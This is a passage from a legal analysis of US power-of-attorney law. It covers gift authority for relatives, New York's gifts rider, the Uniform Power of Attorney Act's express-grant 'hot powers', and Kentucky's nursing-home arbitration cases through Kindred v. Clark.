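A nephew is outside the exemption, so an ordinary gift power would not have let Dominick make gifts to himself. But the typed clause named him as a recipient and removed the limit on amounts, which is all that section 201(b) requires. The section would therefore have given George no protection, and his estate would have had to rely on Dominick's duties, as it did in New York.

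By exempting husbands, wives and children, the rule against self-benefit seems to leave out many of the people most likely to commit financial abuse. Whitton, the model statute's Reporter (its principal drafter), writes that most abusers are people close to the victim, usually relatives or caregivers. She cites a 2006 *Business Week* article on 80,000 reported cases of financial fraud, in which someone close to the victim was responsible more than two-thirds of the time.

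These figures are weaker evidence against the exemption than they appear. They cover financial exploitation in general, including stolen bank cards and diverted pensions, most of which may not involve a power of attorney. "Someone close" also includes caregivers and friends, whom section 201(b) does restrict. Whitton also notes that most agents are relatives, so relatives would probably commit most of the abuse even if they were no more likely than strangers to steal. Judging the exemption would require data on how often each kind of agent abuses their powers, which nobody had collected.

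The drafters reply that principals expect their families to benefit. NCCUSL gives the example of a wife who has an express power to make gifts and whose husband expects the family's yearly gifts to continue. She can continue them, including her own, without a second clause authorizing gifts to herself. If the statute required that clause and the couple's lawyer forgot it, the wife would have to leave herself out once her husband had lost capacity. A dishonest wife might take the money anyway. Whitton cites a warning that even a clear ban on gifts cannot stop an abusive agent from converting the principal's property to the agent's own use.

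This is a good defence of the exemption for spouses, who often own property together and have made decisions together for years. It is less convincing for adult children, whom section 201(b) treats the same way. The drafters, NCCUSL, remark in their comments on successor agents that a power to make gifts or change beneficiaries may suit a spouse but not an adult child who takes over later. Whitton makes the same point through an imaginary client, Douglas, who wants his wife to have unlimited authority to make gifts but wants his oldest son, the successor agent, to have less. The son does not know how much help his parents have given his siblings, and he and his brother are rivals.

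Under the model statute, a spouse's authority as agent ends when either spouse files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. NCCUSL explains that the filing may leave the principal especially vulnerable to self-interested acts. The statute has no similar rule for a son who falls out with his father. Some states had chosen to limit the gifts themselves, which avoids having to guess which relatives are trustworthy. Whitton lists Indiana and Minnesota as states that, by default, cap an agent's yearly gifts to himself at the tax-free amount. A cap allows customary family presents but prevents the agent from using an ordinary gift power to take the whole estate.

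The exemption therefore reflects what principals probably want more than it reflects the strength of the agent's conflict of interest. A son who expects to inherit has at least as much to gain as a neighbour, but a father is much more likely to want his son to have some of his property.

### New York's gifts rider, 2009 to 2021

New York tried to make principals think harder before they authorised gifts. From September 2009, they had to do so in a separate document, later called the statutory gifts rider. Calareso writes that many people believe *Ferrara* prompted the change. The principal had to initial a paragraph in the main power of attorney and sign both documents on the same occasion. They had to sign the rider before a notary and two adult witnesses whom the document did not name as agents. Without a valid rider, the agent could give away no more than $500 a year in total.

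The new law did close at least one gap. Calareso describes *Absolut Care of Three Rivers v. Shah* (2012), a case under the old rules. A daughter had power to deal with her mother's bank accounts but not to make gifts. She opened an account in both their names. Money that a trust owed her mother went into it, and the daughter withdrew some. The court held that her banking power let her open the account and that she had made the withdrawals as a joint owner, not as an agent. Officials then refused her mother Medicaid, the public health programme for people with little money, because they treated the withdrawals as transfers of the mother's assets. Under the newer law, opening the joint account would itself have counted as a gift and required authority in a rider. That protection came from the wider definition of a gift, which the legislature could have adopted without requiring a second document.

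The formality also caused problems. The sponsor's memo for the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3923A* (2019) describes the rider's purpose as "heightened awareness" of the dangers of gifts, a goal that most practitioners thought the rider had not achieved. The forms were so long and complicated that people routinely signed them incorrectly. A principal might have more than twenty places to initial, and the main form had to follow the statute's exact wording. In *Beman v. Siena College* (2015), an appeals court cited the exact-wording requirement when it upheld the dismissal of a complaint that an agent had signed. If a family discovered a mistake after the principal had lost capacity, the principal could no longer sign a correct version.

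The evidence that the rider invalidated documents is fairly good, though anecdotal, but evidence on whether it prevented abuse is missing. The complaints came from lawyers, through a task force the state bar association set up in 2015. Lawyers see the forms that fail and may have to answer for the mistakes. They are less likely to hear about a nephew who gave up when he learned that he would need two witnesses. The memo gives no count of invalid riders or prevented thefts.

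*Ferrara* gives some reason to doubt that another signature would have helped. George read the form and initialled the clause that allowed the gifts, but he lacked advice from anyone other than Dominick. Two independent witnesses might have asked him what he thought the clause meant, but the rider did not require them to.

The governor signed the repeal in December 2020, and it took effect on 13 June 2021. Under the New York State Senate bill, a principal can authorise gifts in the modifications section of the main document. The document must still grant that authority expressly, including any authority for the agent to make gifts to himself. Small customary gifts of up to $5,000 a year in total no longer need a special clause. Some of the formality survived, because under a compromise reported by Nolan (2021) in *Governor Signs Chapter Amendment as Part of New Power of Attorney Law*, two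 disinterested witnesses must sign every power of attorney, whether or not it mentions gifts.

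## Changing who inherits: the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006

By the time George Ferrara died, his nephew had removed almost everything George's will was supposed to pass on. An agent can also change who inherits without spending or taking any of the principal's money, because a will does not cover everything a person owns. A joint account with a right of survivorship goes to the surviving owner, regardless of the will. Life insurance, pensions and many bank accounts go to the person the owner named on a form, and property in a trust passes according to the trust's terms.

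Section 201(a) of NCCUSL's model statute lists acts that an agent may do only if the power of attorney "expressly grants" the authority. Lawyers call these "hot powers". Most of them can change who receives a person's property at death.

### How the shares change while the will stays the same

Suppose the father who appointed his daughter has four children and $800,000, half of it in a savings account and half in a house and shares. His will divides his estate equally among the children, so each stands to receive $200,000. The daughter, as his agent, makes one of her brothers a joint owner of the savings account with a right of survivorship. This changes neither the balance nor the will. When the father dies, the $400,000 in the account goes directly to the brother, and the executor divides the other $400,000 equally among the four children under the will. The brother ends up with $500,000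 and the other three children with $100,000 each.

The daughter may only have wanted her brother to be able to pay their father's bills. She cost herself $100,000, so a rule against benefiting herself would not have stopped her.

The joint account also means that ordinary spending affects the children unequally. Suppose the father needs $200,000 of care before he dies:

| | The brother receives | Each other child receives |
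|---|---|---|
| No joint account, no care costs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| No joint account, $200,000 of care | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Joint account, no care costs | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint account, care paid from the savings | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint account, care paid from the other property | $450,000 | $50,000 |

The joint account is the only reason it matters which property the daughter uses to pay for the care. Her choice is worth $150,000 to the brother, and she needs only a general grant to make it.

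She might do all this without knowing what is in the will. Whitton points out that principals need not tell their agents about their estate plans. The model statute requires an agent to try to preserve the plan, but only to the extent that she actually knows it and preserving it is in the principal's best interest. If she acts in good faith, she is not liable to the disappointed children for failing to preserve it. Under the express-grant rule, however, she had no authority to create survivorship rights unless her father expressly granted it, regardless of what she knew.

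### The acts on the list

A beneficiary designation, the form that names who will receive an account or insurance policy, can change who inherits in the same way. The principal usually loses nothing, since the new beneficiary receives nothing until the principal dies, but the person removed from the form may lose the whole sum. NCCUSL's 1988 model form let an agent with general authority over insurance name the beneficiary, and the 2006 statute withdrew that authority.

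A rule about gifts alone would probably not cover changes of beneficiary. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Terms of Power of Attorney Strictly Construed* describes an Iowa annuity dispute that arose before the state's version of the model statute applied. The court reasoned that simply changing a beneficiary was not a gift.

These changes can be hard to separate from ordinary banking. If a father has named his sister as the beneficiary of an account, and his daughter, acting as his agent, moves the money to a bank with a better rate, the sister loses her claim unless the new account names her too. Whitton mentions a better interest rate as a proper reason for an agent to use a power over survivorship rights or beneficiary designations. With only a general grant, the daughter can close the old account and open the new one but cannot name her aunt on it, so she could disinherit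 her aunt by accident.

Trusts can replace a will altogether. Many people put property into a trust while they are alive and name the relatives who will receive it later. An agent who amends the trust can replace those relatives. If she revokes it, the property returns to the principal and passes under his will when he dies, perhaps to different people. Creating a trust can hurt the principal directly, because he may be unable to get the property back.

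In *Matter of William C. Hansen and Verna Hansen Trust* (2025), Chief Justice Jensen held for the North Dakota Supreme Court that an agent's amendments to a family trust were invalid. The agent was a wife who had amended her husband's share, according to Casemine's commentary *Express Authority and Agent‑Amended Trusts under N.D.C.C. § 59‑14‑02(5)*. North Dakota's trust code lets an agent amend a trust only to the extent that the trust or the power of attorney expressly authorises it. The trial judge had thought this requirement did not apply.

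A gift hurts the principal most directly, because he loses the property at once, as Howard Bankerd did. Gifts are also the only listed act for which NCCUSL supplies limits. A power over survivorship rights has no limit like the annual tax-free amount for gifts unless the principal writes one. The daughter could therefore use a joint account to pass her brother $400,000, even though a gift power would have let her give him only a small part of that each year. NCCUSL suggests that principals restrict such powers to particular accounts or contracts.

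A joint and survivor annuity pays a couple an income while both are alive, then continues to pay the survivor. If an agent waives the principal's right to the survivor's payments, the principal may lose that income when his wife dies and be left short of money. NCCUSL's 1988 form had allowed this waiver, too, under a general grant.

The law firm Haynes Boone describes a dispute of this kind, *Havlik*, involving a University of Chicago retirement plan. A form would have redirected a member's benefits from his spouse to trusts for his grandchildren. The change needed the spouse's consent, which the spouse's son-in-law tried to give under a power of attorney. The university rejected the form, and the Seventh Circuit agreed that the son-in-law lacked authority. Federal pension law did not settle whether an agent could sign such a waiver, so the judges applied Wisconsin's statute. It required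 an express grant, but the spouse had given only general authority over retirement accounts.

Disclaiming property means refusing it, usually so that it passes to the next person in line. If the father's sister leaves him $100,000 and his children are next in line, his daughter could refuse the money on his behalf and receive a share of it herself. That might make sense if he is rich and his heirs would otherwise pay estate tax, but it would be a serious loss if he needs the money for a nursing home. NCCUSL made this item optional because some states already let agents and trustees disclaim property without special wording.

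### Delegation, trusteeship and email

Section 201(a) also requires an express grant for an agent to delegate authority or to exercise the principal's fiduciary powers, which the principal holds for someone else's benefit. Neither action gives property away or changes who inherits it.

Suppose the daughter is moving abroad and wants her husband to take over as her father's agent. Under the statute, her husband would also be an agent, with the same duties as hers. But the father chose his daughter, and he may know little about how her husband handles money. If the father has lost capacity, he cannot object to the husband or dismiss him.

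The risk that a dishonest delegate would take the father's property cannot be the whole explanation, because a general grant lets the daughter hire an investment manager to decide what to buy and sell, and he could also lose a great deal of money. The difference seems to be that she still supervises a manager, whereas her husband would take her place. The Supreme Court of Maryland observed in *King v. Bankerd* that someone who decides to make a gift usually decides who will receive it. Someone who appoints an agent usually chooses the agent too, and a father who trusts his daughter has not said that he trusts anyone she might choose.

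Suppose the father holds fiduciary powers as the trustee of a fund that his late sister set up for her disabled son. He controls the money but may use it only for his nephew. If his daughter exercised his powers as trustee, she could harm the nephew without touching her father's property or estate plan. A father who lets his daughter manage everything he owns has probably not thought about money he manages for somebody else.

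The father might still have good reasons to name this power. *Don't Get Burned*, an article on Colorado's version of the statute, explains that the power lets the agent act as trustee before anyone has used the trust's own procedure for replacing the father. The agent could then pay the nephew's bills without waiting for that procedure. But the father's consent does little to protect the nephew, who had no part in the power of attorney. The statute protects the nephew through a further condition, that the principal must have authority to delegate the power.

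The 2006 text has seven acts and an optional eighth, disclaimers. In 2016, NCCUSL added another act that has little to do with inheritance, exercising authority over the content of the principal's electronic communications. It did so to match a model law on digital assets. Manns (2022), in *Donative Hot-Powers Cases Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, therefore counts nine types of power. The ninth is also optional, so a state's own list may be shorter.

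An agent who reads the father's emails might learn things that help her take his money, but the more obvious harm is to his privacy and that of the people who wrote to him. The revision also left an inconsistency, because another section still gives agents with general authority access to communications intended for the principal, including electronic ones.

The best explanation for requiring an express grant for delegation, fiduciary powers and access to email is that a principal who signs a broad grant is unlikely to have had them in mind. These acts can involve a conflict of interest, but they don't have to.

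### Why the principal has to name the act

The official comment gives one reason for the whole list, "the risk those acts pose to the principal's property and estate plan". NCCUSL accepts that a principal may need to give an agent some of these powers, and hopes the principal will get advice first.

The rule guards against two risks, which fall on different people. A gift or a disclaimer may leave the principal with less to live on. Adding a survivor to an account may cost him nothing, with most of the loss falling on his heirs. His heirs have no right to the money while he is alive, since he could rewrite his will and leave them out. The rule therefore protects his choice about his property, and it helps his heirs only because he chose them. That is also why he can waive the rule with a line in the document.

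A father who notices the joint account while he is well can ask his daughter and the bank to reverse it, or change his will to compensate the other children. Once he loses capacity, he can do neither, and the other children may not learn about the account until he dies.

Whitton also supports the requirement as a "safety valve" that should make the principal and the lawyer consider, when the document is signed, whether the agent needs a power and what its limits should be. NCCUSL designed its standard form to encourage this. A principal can grant authority over thirteen ordinary subjects, from real estate to taxes, by initialling one line, "All Preceding Subjects". The hot powers come afterwards, under a warning that they could significantly reduce his property or change who receives it at his death, and he must initial each one separately.

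Requiring separate initials should keep a principal from signing without thinking. It is less useful if the lawyer routinely includes every power, or if the principal, like George Ferrara, has no independent lawyer. The initials show that the principal saw the words, but not that he understood how the powers could affect his will.

The list also helps banks, because a clerk who cannot tell whether an agent is loyal can still check whether the document authorises her to change a beneficiary. In the national survey that preceded the statute, 63 per cent of the lawyers who replied reported occasional trouble getting banks and others to accept a power of attorney, and another 17 per cent reported frequent trouble. A power that nobody will accept is useless to an incapacitated principal. NCCUSL therefore protected anyone who accepts a notarised power in good faith, without requiring banks to investigate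 agents, and allowed courts to penalise unreasonable refusals. The prefatory note describes the heightened requirements for hot powers as one of the safeguards that principals get in exchange for these rules.

A Missouri financial institution, First Community, did roughly that when two agents named Rowley asked to replace the Archdiocese of St Louis as the beneficiary of the principal's accounts. The power of attorney let them use the principal's property "to benefit them, the Agents". According to an opinion published by Missouri Courts, First Community refused because it was unsure whether this wording covered the change. In September 2022 it asked a court to decide who owned the money and paid the balance into court. Missouri had its own express-grant rule, which NCCUSL cites as a forerunner of section 201(a). Legal Newsline reports that the Archdiocese won the $256,530.58 in the accounts.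 The principal had allowed the agents to benefit themselves but had not expressly allowed them to do so by changing the beneficiary.

The rule can also frustrate a principal who would have wanted the change. Suppose the only beneficiary named on the father's life insurance has died, and he had told everyone that he wanted his grandchildren to have the money. Unless the power of attorney expressly allows his daughter to change beneficiaries, she cannot name them. Whitton notes that withholding the power to make gifts may also prevent an agent from reducing the principal's property to qualify the principal for Medicaid, or from saving estate tax. If the agent's authority is too narrow, the family may still need a guardian.

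Michigan reduced this problem when it enacted the Uniform Act, which took effect there in July 2024. Its version lets an agent act without an express grant if a judge has given the authority. The daughter can then take her evidence about the grandchildren to a court, although the family will have to pay for the hearing.

### What lawyers' surveys show about abuse

Worry about abuse was one of the main reasons legislatures extended express-grant rules beyond gifts. Whitton writes that abusive agents were also using trusts, survivorship rights and beneficiary designations to exploit principals. There is little evidence of how often they did so.

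The evidence on abuse consists mainly of three surveys of lawyers. The most recent is the national survey that the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trust and Estate Acts conducted before the 2006 statute. Whitton analysed its 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions, in which 53 per cent of lawyers had seen fewer than five cases of abuse. In a 1996 survey by English and Wolff, 62 per cent put the rate of misuse at one per cent or less. Schilling's 1995 report on a questionnaire from the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, a lawyers' association, found that 68 per cent knew of no abuse and most of the others knew of one or two cases.

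The surveys agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share a weakness. A lawyer usually sees a power of attorney when the principal signs it and may never learn how the agent used it. Lawyers also have no files on people who download a form, and when Whitton wrote, nobody had studied whether abuse was more common without legal advice. Many respondents were specialists, whose clients may be richer or better advised than most.

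The figures are also easy to misread. The 53 per cent is a share of lawyers, not of agents. A lawyer who had drafted a hundred powers and seen four abused would count towards the 53 per cent, although only four per cent of his clients had suffered. A lawyer who had seen ten cases of abuse in a long career might have an even lower rate.

More than 70 per cent of the lawyers in the Board's survey nevertheless wanted statutes to require express words for gifts. This is consistent with their low estimates of abuse, because a precaution that takes one line can be justified against a rare loss if the loss is large. None of these surveys compared states with and without an express-grant rule, so they cannot show how much abuse the rule prevents.

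English and Wolff were wary of regulating powers of attorney heavily. They argued that if the law made them too difficult to use, people would choose other devices that might be easier to abuse. For example, a father who finds the form too confusing may make his daughter a joint owner of his savings account, and she will then inherit all of it. This is a good argument against having courts supervise every agent, but a fairly weak one against giving the principal a line to initial.

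### Whether courts apply the rule

Manns gives some reason to doubt that the express-grant rule is easy to apply, even though it depends on the words in a document. About thirty US jurisdictions had adopted the model statute in the fifteen years after its approval, but he found only a dozen or so judicial opinions, some unpublished, on the hot powers that transfer property for less than its value. He analysed fourteen decisions and concluded that only the power to make gifts had received meaningful attention. For the other powers, he found that courts had permitted transfers without recognising that these required express authority, which the agents did not appear to have.

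Fourteen decisions cannot show how often courts make this mistake, let alone how often agents do. Most families never sue, and they have less to sue about when the document plainly grants the agent the power. But the errors Manns describes favour the agent, so the protection is weaker in practice than under the statute as written.

One likely cause is that these acts can be mistaken for other transactions. A change in survivorship rights, for example, may appear in the records as a new bank account. In New York's *Absolut Care* case, which was decided under different rules, the court treated the daughter's joint account as ordinary banking. Judges also depend on the parties' lawyers to raise the right section of the statute.

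By contrast, the North Dakota, Missouri and Seventh Circuit decisions refused to infer the missing authority, over a trust, a beneficiary designation and an annuity waiver respectively. They show that courts can enforce the rule beyond gifts when the parties argue about it, but three decisions are too few to establish a trend. They do not contradict Manns, since the North Dakota and Missouri decisions applied other state statutes.

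### When the agent already has the power

Even perfect enforcement would not solve what Whitton considers the main problem, which is that an abusive agent usually has authority for the transaction. She imagines a mother who sets up joint accounts with equal survivorship rights for her four children. The mother gives her eldest daughter express power to change those rights, expecting her to use it if one of the children dies or another bank offers a better rate. After the mother loses capacity, the daughter falls out with a sister and removes her from the accounts. Section 201(a) does not prevent this because the power of attorney expressly grants the authority to do it. The sister would have to prove that the eldest daughter misused the power.

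Recent cases also show agents causing losses by breaching their duties. ElderLawAnswers' *Agent Under POA Liable for Breach of Fiduciary Duties* reports *In re Beam*, a Pennsylvania decision of July 2025. Dorothy Beam had appointed her great-niece as her agent in 2016, and the great-niece later emptied Beam's bank accounts without explanation. A lower court approved the great-niece's accounting and made her pay only what Beam owed to a nursing facility. The Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed because there was uncontested evidence that the great-niece had breached her duties. The State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Sanders v. Fox* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 appeal in which the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld a finding that an agent was liable for breach of fiduciary duty and conversion, the wrongful taking of someone else's property.

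These remedies apply only after the money is gone and someone has discovered the loss. The Act gives banks one way to intervene earlier. A bank may refuse even a valid power of attorney if it reports to the local adult protective services office a good-faith belief that the agent may be abusing the principal, or knows that someone else has made such a report. Whitton thinks this may be the only effective way to stop an agent who has authority for a transaction but is misusing it. But it depends on an employee noticing something wrong, and a bank has no duty to ask why a daughter is taking her sister's name off an account.

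## Giving up a jury trial: the Kentucky nursing-home cases (2012 to 2025)

An agent can also give up legal rights other than property or a place in a will. Since 2012, Kentucky's highest court has had to decide in a series of cases whether a relative who admits someone to a nursing home can sign away that person's right to sue in court.

The facts hardly vary from case to case. A parent or spouse signs a power of attorney and later becomes too ill to live at home. The daughter or wife named as agent arranges a place in a nursing home, where an employee hands her the admission papers. They include an arbitration agreement, under which a private arbitrator will decide any future dispute between the resident and the home, with no judge, no jury and no ordinary appeal. The agreement is usually optional, but she signs it with everything else. The resident dies, often within months. The family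 sues over the quality of care, and the home asks the judge to send the case to arbitration.

A daughter who signs on admission day is giving up a trial over injuries that have not happened yet. Most decisions about lawsuits come after the injury. An agent who settles a claim, for example, knows what happened to the principal and what the other side is offering.

### Ping v. Beverly (2012)

The leading decision is the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc.* (2012). In 1998 Alma Duncan gave her daughter, Donna Ping, a durable power of attorney to do "every act and thing whatsoever requisite and necessary to be done". The document listed powers over Duncan's property, money and medical care. Under its terms, the list did not limit the general power, and the document was to be interpreted liberally.

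Ping did not need to use it until early 2006, when her mother broke a leg and then had a stroke. On 17 March she moved her mother to a home in Frankfort run by Beverly Enterprises. By her account, the admissions director gave her a stack of documents that he called the standard application packet, and she signed where he pointed without reading them. The heading of the arbitration agreement stated that it was not a condition of admission. A warning in bold capitals stated that the parties were giving up their constitutional right to a judge and jury, and the resident had thirty days to cancel. Mrs Duncan died about six months after she moved in. Her daughter, as executrix, sued the owners for negligence and for violating nursing-home statutes.

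The trial judge refused to order arbitration. An intermediate appeal court disagreed because it thought Ping had almost unlimited authority, but the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's ruling. Justice Abramson's opinion started from the rule that general words are confined to the document's main business, the same rule that had defeated Carl von Wedel's friend. Mrs Duncan's document was mainly about her property and her medical care. Its general words covered whatever was "requisite" or "necessary" for those purposes, and the arbitration agreement was neither, because the nursing home would have admitted her without it.

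The result might have been different if the home had required the arbitration agreement for admission. Courts in Tennessee and Georgia had held that an agent with power over health care could sign such an agreement, because signing it was part of getting the care. Courts in Maryland, Nebraska, Mississippi and Florida had refused to infer this authority when the agreement was optional, though an appeal court in New Mexico had inferred it.

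Beverly also argued that Ping had apparent authority because her mother's document was so broadly worded. Abramson answered that Beverly could not reasonably read more authority into the document than it granted. Mrs Duncan had conveyed nothing else to Beverly, because the stroke had left her unable to. Beverly had also not relied on the signature to its detriment. It would apparently have admitted Mrs Duncan anyway, so it had lost only the benefit of the arbitration agreement.

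### Acts a reasonable agent should not infer

Abramson found further support in comment h to section 2.02 of the *Restatement*, on implied authority. The comment deals with agents whose instructions leave them some discretion, and describes three types of act that a reasonable agent should believe the principal does not intend to authorise. The Kentucky Supreme Court reproduced the comment in full in *Extendicare Homes, Inc. v. Whisman* (2015).

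The comment first discusses crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as fraud or assault). It then states that acts that offer the principal "no prospect of economic advantage", such as gifts, "require specific authorization", even if the agent knows that the principal is generous in matters unconnected with the agency.

The last type is lawful acts whose legal consequences are "significant and separate from the transaction specifically directed by the principal". One of the comment's examples is giving a lender a security interest in the principal's property, which lets the lender take the property if the debt goes unpaid. Another is signing a confession of judgment, which lets a creditor win in court without a trial. Before doing such an act, the agent should consider whether a person with the principal's interests and objectives "would be likely to anticipate" it, given what the principal asked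 for.

The wording requires specific authority for a gift, but it lets an agent perform a collateral act if she judges that the principal would have expected it. A farmer who sends an agent to borrow money for a barn would probably expect the lender to want security. If he sent her to sell hay, he would not expect her to mortgage the farm.

Abramson classed the optional arbitration agreement as a collateral act. Of the comment's two examples, the confession of judgment is the closer comparison, because the signer also gives up a trial in advance. But a debtor who confesses judgment loses the chance to defend himself as well, while a resident who agrees to arbitrate still gets a hearing.

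She concluded that authority to waive access to the courts "is not to be inferred lightly" unless the document lets the agent settle claims or contains other express words about resolving disputes. That sentence could mean that courts should be cautious about inferring the authority, or that the document must grant it expressly, and Kentucky lawyers struggled with it. A 2013 article in Bench & Bar, the state bar association's magazine, interpreted *Ping* to mean that an agent could use only the powers that the principal had specifically listed.

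### The clear-statement rule in Whisman (2015)

*Whisman* combined three cases in which the agents had different powers from Ping's. Van Buren Adams had authorised his daughter, Belinda Whisman, to sign contracts and agreements and to "institute or defend suits concerning my property or rights". Joe Wellner had authorised his wife, Beverly, to sue for money due to him and to make contracts "of every nature in relation to both real and personal property". Olive Clark had granted the broadest power, authorising her daughter Janis to handle "all matters affecting me and/or my estate in any possible way". Each agent had signed an optional arbitration agreement when her relative entered a nursing home, and each sued the home after the relative died.

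The court refused, by four votes to three, to send any of the cases to arbitration. Justice Venters first examined what each document allowed. Belinda Whisman's power over lawsuits did not cover the arbitration agreement, because when she signed it she had not brought or defended a suit and her father had no claim to sue over. Venters accepted that the same power would have let her settle an actual lawsuit or send an existing dispute to arbitration.

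Venters's reasoning about Beverly Wellner is harder to accept. She could make contracts relating to her husband's property, and a personal injury claim counts as personal property in Kentucky. The arbitration agreement's whole purpose was to settle how the parties would deal with claims, including any injury claim he had against the home. Yet Venters held that the agreement related only to her husband's constitutional rights.

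Olive Clark's words were too broad for this kind of reading. Venters had "considerable doubt" that she had consciously intended to give up a jury trial, but thought that her document covered it whatever she had intended. He did not have to take the words so literally, since the Third Circuit had read von Wedel's similarly broad grant more narrowly. Under Comment h, he could also have asked whether Mrs Clark would have anticipated the agreement when she gave her daughter charge of her affairs, and the answer might well have been no.

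The majority instead adopted a new rule that an agent could not waive the principal's rights to go to court and to have a jury unless the power of attorney clearly expressed that authority. Venters noted that the Kentucky Constitution calls trial by jury "sacred" and "inviolate". He added that people often sign durable powers long before they expect to enter a nursing home, and that adding a line to allow arbitration would not burden a principal who wanted it. He also compared the waiver to acts that nobody would infer from a general power to do everything, such as putting the principal's child up for adoption, consenting to an arranged marriage for the principal or binding the principal to servitude.

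The rule changed the outcome only for Mrs Clark's estate, since the majority had already found the other two documents too narrow.

Justice Abramson, who had written *Ping*, dissented. Mrs Duncan's document had not included a general power to make contracts, and Abramson thought such a power naturally included contracts to arbitrate. She found the comparison with servitude absurd, because arbitration agreements are commonplace and change only who decides a person's claims. She pointed out that under Kentucky's court rules, a litigant waives a jury unless he demands one in writing within ten days of the last pleading. She also saw no way to define the new rule. Agents compromise constitutional rights all the time, including the right to acquire property, so a rule that covered every such right would overturn agency law. A rule that covered only jury trials would single out arbitration, which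 federal law does not allow.

Justice Noble, who joined her, also objected to how lawyers and judges were reading *Ping*. Kentucky's tradition of strict reading came from powers given for one job, such as signing a bond in a particular lawsuit. In a document meant to cover whatever an incapacitated person might need, the listed powers are examples, and treating them as limits punishes the drafter for including them. Noble still agreed with the result in *Ping*, because Mrs Duncan had allowed only "requisite and necessary" acts and an optional agreement was not necessary.

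### Why the US Supreme Court struck down the rule

Kindred, which ran the home where Joe Wellner and Olive Clark had lived, took their two cases to the U.S. Supreme Court. Extendicare, the company Belinda Whisman had sued, did not seek review there, so the judgment in her favour became final.

The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements except on grounds that would defeat any contract. In *Kindred Nursing Centers L. P. v. Clark* (2017), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kentucky's rule violated the Act. Justice Kagan explained that a state may refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement because of fraud, for example, since fraud defeats other contracts too. But it may not single out arbitration agreements, even through a rule that never mentions arbitration and instead targets their defining features, mainly giving up a trial before a judge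 or jury. Kentucky required special words to give up that trial, so Kagan called its rule "too tailor-made to arbitration agreements" to survive.

The Kentucky majority had insisted that the rule protected fundamental rights generally. Kagan asked which other rights it would protect in practice. The state constitution also guarantees property and free speech, yet no Kentucky judge had suggested that an agent would now need express authority to sell the principal's furniture or sign a non-disclosure agreement. Kagan called the contracts that the majority did mention, such as arranged marriages and servitude, "utterly fanciful", and likened the rule to one that applied to arbitration agreements and black swans.

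In a footnote to the opinion, Kagan pointed out that nothing in Kentucky law suggested an agent needed explicit authority to settle a claim or to agree to a trial without a jury, though each gives up a jury trial as surely as arbitration does. She took this as a sign that the majority's real concern was arbitration.

The families argued that the Act governs only the enforcement of contracts, while Kentucky's rule decided whether a contract existed. Kagan replied that on this view a state could declare everyone incompetent to sign an arbitration agreement, and the Act would mean nothing. Public Citizen's *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* describes the consumer group's related argument, made in support of the families, that federal law promotes arbitration only between parties who have actually agreed to it, and that state agency law decides whether an agent's signature counts as the principal's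 agreement. That is correct, but under Kagan's reading the state must use the same test of agreement for arbitration as for other contracts.

Justice Thomas dissented alone, on the ground that the Act does not apply in state courts. Justice Gorsuch took no part.

### Whether the rule was sound agency law

The Court in *Clark* did not decide whether Kentucky's rule made sense as agency law. The justices were applying a federal statute that requires equal treatment for arbitration agreements. They did not discuss comment h or ask what Mrs Clark would have expected. Kagan also wrote that a state court may announce a new rule in an arbitration case if the rule really applies generally.

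The charge of hidden hostility to arbitration therefore depends on how a court treats comparable acts. Comment h is fairly safe from that charge because it does not mention arbitration, and its examples of collateral acts are things that agents do sign. If a court applied the same test to mortgages, confessions of judgment and advance releases of liability, a nursing home would have little ground to complain when the court also applied it to arbitration. The Kentucky majority chose comparisons to acts by agents that were unlikely to come before it, so its rule visibly affected only arbitration.

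Kagan's point about settlements is good evidence that Kentucky treated settlement and arbitration unequally, but it does not show that agency law should treat them alike. An agent who settles can weigh a known injury against a known offer. An agent who agrees to arbitrate before any dispute has neither to weigh, and the principal is less likely to have had that decision in mind. Venters drew nearly the same distinction when he interpreted the power to bring lawsuits. But he then based the clear-statement rule on the sacredness of jury trials, a reason that ought to apply to settlements too.

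Abramson argued in dissent that if Adams had objected to arbitration, he could have barred his daughter from agreeing to it, just as his power of attorney expressly barred her from giving away his property or making him answerable for other people's debts. The same objection would apply to any express-grant rule. It would be persuasive if most principals knew about arbitration agreements when they signed their powers of attorney. A principal who has never heard of them will neither permit nor prohibit them, so the law has to set a default.

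### What survived

*Clark* required the Kentucky judges to enforce the agreement that Janis Clark had signed, and to decide whether their rule had influenced their reading of Joe Wellner's power of attorney. In *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Wellner* (2017), the Kentucky Supreme Court held, again by four votes to three, that it had not. Venters pointed out that the majority had been willing to infer authority to arbitrate from Mrs Clark's general words, and from a power to bring lawsuits once a dispute existed. The ordinary reading of Wellner's document therefore stood, and his widow could still sue in court.

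The decision supports that reading less than it appears to, because the majority did not interpret the document again. It reasoned that Kindred had challenged only the clear-statement rule, and that the federal decision required a new interpretation only if that rule had affected the original one.

Justice Hughes, dissenting, thought the same bias against arbitration lay behind both. She tested the majority's distinction between property and constitutional rights on everyday contracts. Suppose an elderly man wants to stay in his own house, and his daughter, as his agent, needs to have it altered. All the local builders, and the agencies that could provide care and meals at home, use contracts with arbitration clauses. Insurance policies, apartment leases and brokerage agreements contain them too. If an arbitration clause concerns only constitutional rights, an agent with power over property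 seems unable to agree to any of these clauses, and perhaps unable to sign the contracts.

This is a strong objection to the majority's reasoning about property, but a weaker one to the test in comment h. The daughter needs a builder to alter the house, and no builder will work without the clause, so accepting it is part of the task her father gave her. Kindred's agreement, however, was a separate document, and Joe Wellner could have been admitted to the nursing home without it.

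Kentucky's later cases mostly follow that line. The Kentucky Supreme Court reviewed two of them in *Lexington Alzheimer's Investors, LLC v. Norris* (2025). In *LP Louisville East v. Patton* (2020), a father had given his son the powers "necessary or desirable" for the father's support and health. The home would not admit the father without an arbitration agreement, and the court held that the son had authority to sign it. In *Jackson v. Legacy Health Services* (2022), a son who was his mother's court-appointed guardian signed an optional arbitration agreement. The court held that he lacked authority to sign it, because a guardian may give up a ward's civil rights only as far as the ward's care requires.

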